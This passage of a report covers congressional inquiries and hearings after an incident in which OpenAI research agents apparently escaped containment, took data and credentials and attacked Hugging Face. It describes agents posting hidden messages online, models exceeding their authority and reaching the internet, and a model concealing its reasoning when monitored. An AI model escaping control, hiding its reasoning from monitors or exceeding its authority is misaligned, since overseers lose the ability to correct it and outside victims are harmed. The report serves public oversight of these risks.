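| 10 August | Casar and 18 other House Democrats | The Speaker of the House | Public hearings with AI chief executives | None |
| 2 September | Casar | OpenAI and Anthropic | Full answers | 15 September |
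| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal | OpenAI | Answers to seven questions | 24 September |
| 9 September | Josh Hawley | OpenAI | Answers to 16 questions | 1 October |
| 29 October | Casar and 19 other House Democrats | OpenAI | Answers to 11 sets of questions | 13 November |

Ogles, a Republican, and Ramirez, a Democrat, lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also pointed out that safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers can stop it from helping the people investigating a hack. A private briefing might get franker answers than a hearing, but the public can't check those answers later.

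Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the main August letter, though press reports often name only Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. The total matches Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), which counts 28 members besides him. The signatories were in the minority in the House and could not compel OpenAI to answer.

Many of their questions were about the course of the attack. Others were about how far OpenAI controlled its models generally. The text from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) includes these:

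- How often in the past year had a model used inside the company gone beyond what it was authorised to do?
- Had anyone warned OpenAI that such an incident might happen?
- Had any model left notes or code to help later models escape oversight?
- Which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of its successors?
- What did OpenAI still not know?

One question was about a decision OpenAI made before the incident. According to the members, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests for *long-range autonomy*, roughly a model's ability to pursue a goal by itself for a long time. That month it released a model that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity, but without certain safeguards against misalignment that its own policy prescribed. Its reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but if the members are right, OpenAI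 could not reliably test for that.

On the same day, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for immediate public hearings. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath, and independent experts to testify as well (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

### OpenAI's reply and what it left out

OpenAI replied on 31 August. It referred the members to a conference presentation, its own report, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It also said it was building an automated shutdown system, had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, and would watch more closely which tools its models used and what steps they took.

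These publications answered many of the members' questions about the attack. Casar wrote back two days later, listing the questions he considered unanswered.

| Question | What Casar said OpenAI had provided |
|---|---|
| How often had models reached the internet without permission? | A footnote acknowledging earlier activity in May and June, without a count |
| Were the safeguards required by its own policy in place before the test? | Nothing |
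| How often had models used inside the company exceeded their authority, and whom had OpenAI told? | Nothing |
| Had it informed law enforcement or any government agency? | No agency named |
| What instructions and scoring did the agents have? | Descriptions, but not the originals |
| Had it found every unauthorised action? | No answer |
| What happened to the data and credentials the agents took? | No answer |
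| Would it guarantee that nothing similar happened again? | No answer |

OpenAI also withheld the logs. It may have had good reason not to publish them, since they could contain working methods of attack and other companies' private data, but it could still have offered to show them to a committee in confidence. No developer could honestly have given a guarantee, and saying nothing was better than giving a false one. But OpenAI could have said that it was unable to give one, which would have been useful to members deciding whether to legislate.

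The most serious omission was a count of how often models had exceeded their authority. Without that count, nobody outside the company can tell whether the July incident was an exception or just the first time the victim noticed.

Anthropic received a similar letter, and Casar thought its response was no better than OpenAI's. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says that Anthropic also withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions. For example, it did not tell him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their containers in the past year. Anthropic's published search of its transcripts partly answers that question, but the company was looking for serious break-ins, and Casar had asked about every breach of a boundary.

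### Hidden messages and a model that is harder to monitor

In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had learned of its agents' apparent posts on a German website, why it had not disclosed them, and which other sites the agents had used. He also asked for a list of every escape. The researchers who found the posts suggested that OpenAI had known about them by June and had cut off access. An OpenAI employee had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

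He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigators. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that they had received data on only one week, while Casar gave the period as 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days. Either way, the investigators could not examine the message boards from May or what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their findings are good evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, but they only weakly indicate how common such behaviour was.

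The letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) also covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew someone was monitoring it. Blumenthal asked about two technical changes, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". These terms generally refer to a model repeating internal calculations before it writes anything, so less of its reasoning appears as text. Investigators had reconstructed the July attack largely by reading the agents' written reasoning.

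Three days before the release, OpenAI had told House members that it would monitor its models more closely. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI had promised to monitor its models' actions, and the new model only made its reasoning harder to see. But a member of Congress who had read only the reply would have expected monitoring to get easier.

Hawley's letter was dated the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that Hawley called it reckless for OpenAI to have continued testing after it detected the behaviour. Hawley chairs a subcommittee and described his inquiry as an investigation, so the false-statements law would more clearly cover a knowingly false answer to him than one to Casar, who wrote without a committee's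 backing.

OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. He also called the incident a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, had asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they need to assess its models themselves, which would make the government less dependent on the company's answers.

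That week OpenAI also changed its position on regulation again. It asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This is much closer to Altman's position in 2023 than in 2025. Incident reporting would have been more relevant to the July attack than evaluations before deployment, which would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI never meant to deploy it.

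### The hearing Altman declined to attend

On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". He said he had invited Altman, who declined. The witnesses were Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos.

They could tell the senators a lot about what had happened, partly because OpenAI had let METR investigate. But they could not say why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue in June, or how many earlier incidents the company knew about. Senator Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

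Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. As Liu reports, he explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Developers could train other models to translate it, but he thought that solution was brittle. He wanted independent evaluation throughout development, and he wanted developers to keep models' reasoning open to human inspection.

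Senators also made the argument about China. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters saw the United States as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate uncontrolled. His point weakens the claim that China would tolerate uncontrolled AI, but China could still develop powerful AI quickly while tightly controlling who uses it.

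Hawley proposed that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Ohm said existing negligence and product-liability law might already allow some claims, but that criminal laws usually require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult when an agent acted by itself. He suggested *strict liability*, under which a victim need not prove that the company was careless, for agents that cause injury or death or damage critical infrastructure. That would give a company a reason to make sure it was right about its control over a model, since a sincere but mistaken belief would not protect it from liability.

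A court may consider some of this first. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit was completely without merit.

### A second pause

When the witnesses testified, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. OpenAI gave these dates in November in its account *Managing frontier AI risk*.

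This pause was separate from the one OpenAI had announced in August. Altman had said on a podcast in July that OpenAI had "paused training", and the House members asked whether he meant all models or only the one involved. OpenAI gave a fuller public answer on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold.

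In its reply to Congress, OpenAI told the House members that it was now harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. Twenty days later, in September, it had to stop work because a model had reached the internet. The statement may still have been true, since "harder" doesn't mean impossible and the September model may have been doing something other than a safety test. But the incident showed that OpenAI hadn't solved the problem.

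OpenAI's response had improved, though. In June its staff looked at an alert and let the test continue, but in September the company halted its most advanced work for 11 days over what it described as limited access.

In their letter of 29 October, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI later said that this pause had ended four weeks before the letter. The members may have had out-of-date information, or they may have meant the pause on larger training runs, which OpenAI had put on hold in August.

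### The warnings and the fired researchers

The October letter also returned to the August question of whether anyone had warned OpenAI. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that months before the attack, two employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The members said OpenAI's August reply did not mention these warnings.

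If that account is right, the omission matters more than the missing logs. The members had asked directly, and the answer would have led them to see the incident as the result of a risk executives had accepted to move faster, rather than as an unforeseen failure.

The letter mainly concerned OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, who had co-written the outside investigation of the July attack. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for speaking up about safety. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Constantin reports that the members asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking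 to safety groups or oversight bodies.

A company can have legitimate reasons to punish leaks, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. But legislators cannot inspect a model themselves, so they depend on employees who can contradict an official answer. If staff believe they will lose their jobs for talking to outsiders, Congress will hear less from them, whatever OpenAI's reasons were in this case.

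### Training without live internet

OpenAI's November account contains more definite commitments than its reply to Congress. OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and continually tests the containment by having its strongest models try to break out. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The rule about internet access resembles William Dally's argument that an AI can affect only what people have connected it to. The July agents got out through the package service, so the rule's value depends on whether it also covers the services around a training run. A model has no route to exploit if those services are offline too, but if any of them still has a connection, OpenAI is again relying on software to keep the model away from it.

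Using strong models to attack the containment is a sensible way to find such routes before another model does. But a failed attack is less informative than a successful one, because the attacking model may have held back or missed a route that a more capable model will later find.

OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, in which a developer states a specific claim, such as that a model cannot reach outside systems during training, and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it. Industries such as nuclear power have long used this method. It puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that a system is safe enough, instead of letting work continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous. In June, that burden had effectively been on the staff who received the alert.

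In 2025 Altman told the Senate that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be disastrous. OpenAI now has its own system of prior approval, and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company still decides whether its own evidence is good enough. In 2023 Altman had wanted a licensing agency to make that decision.
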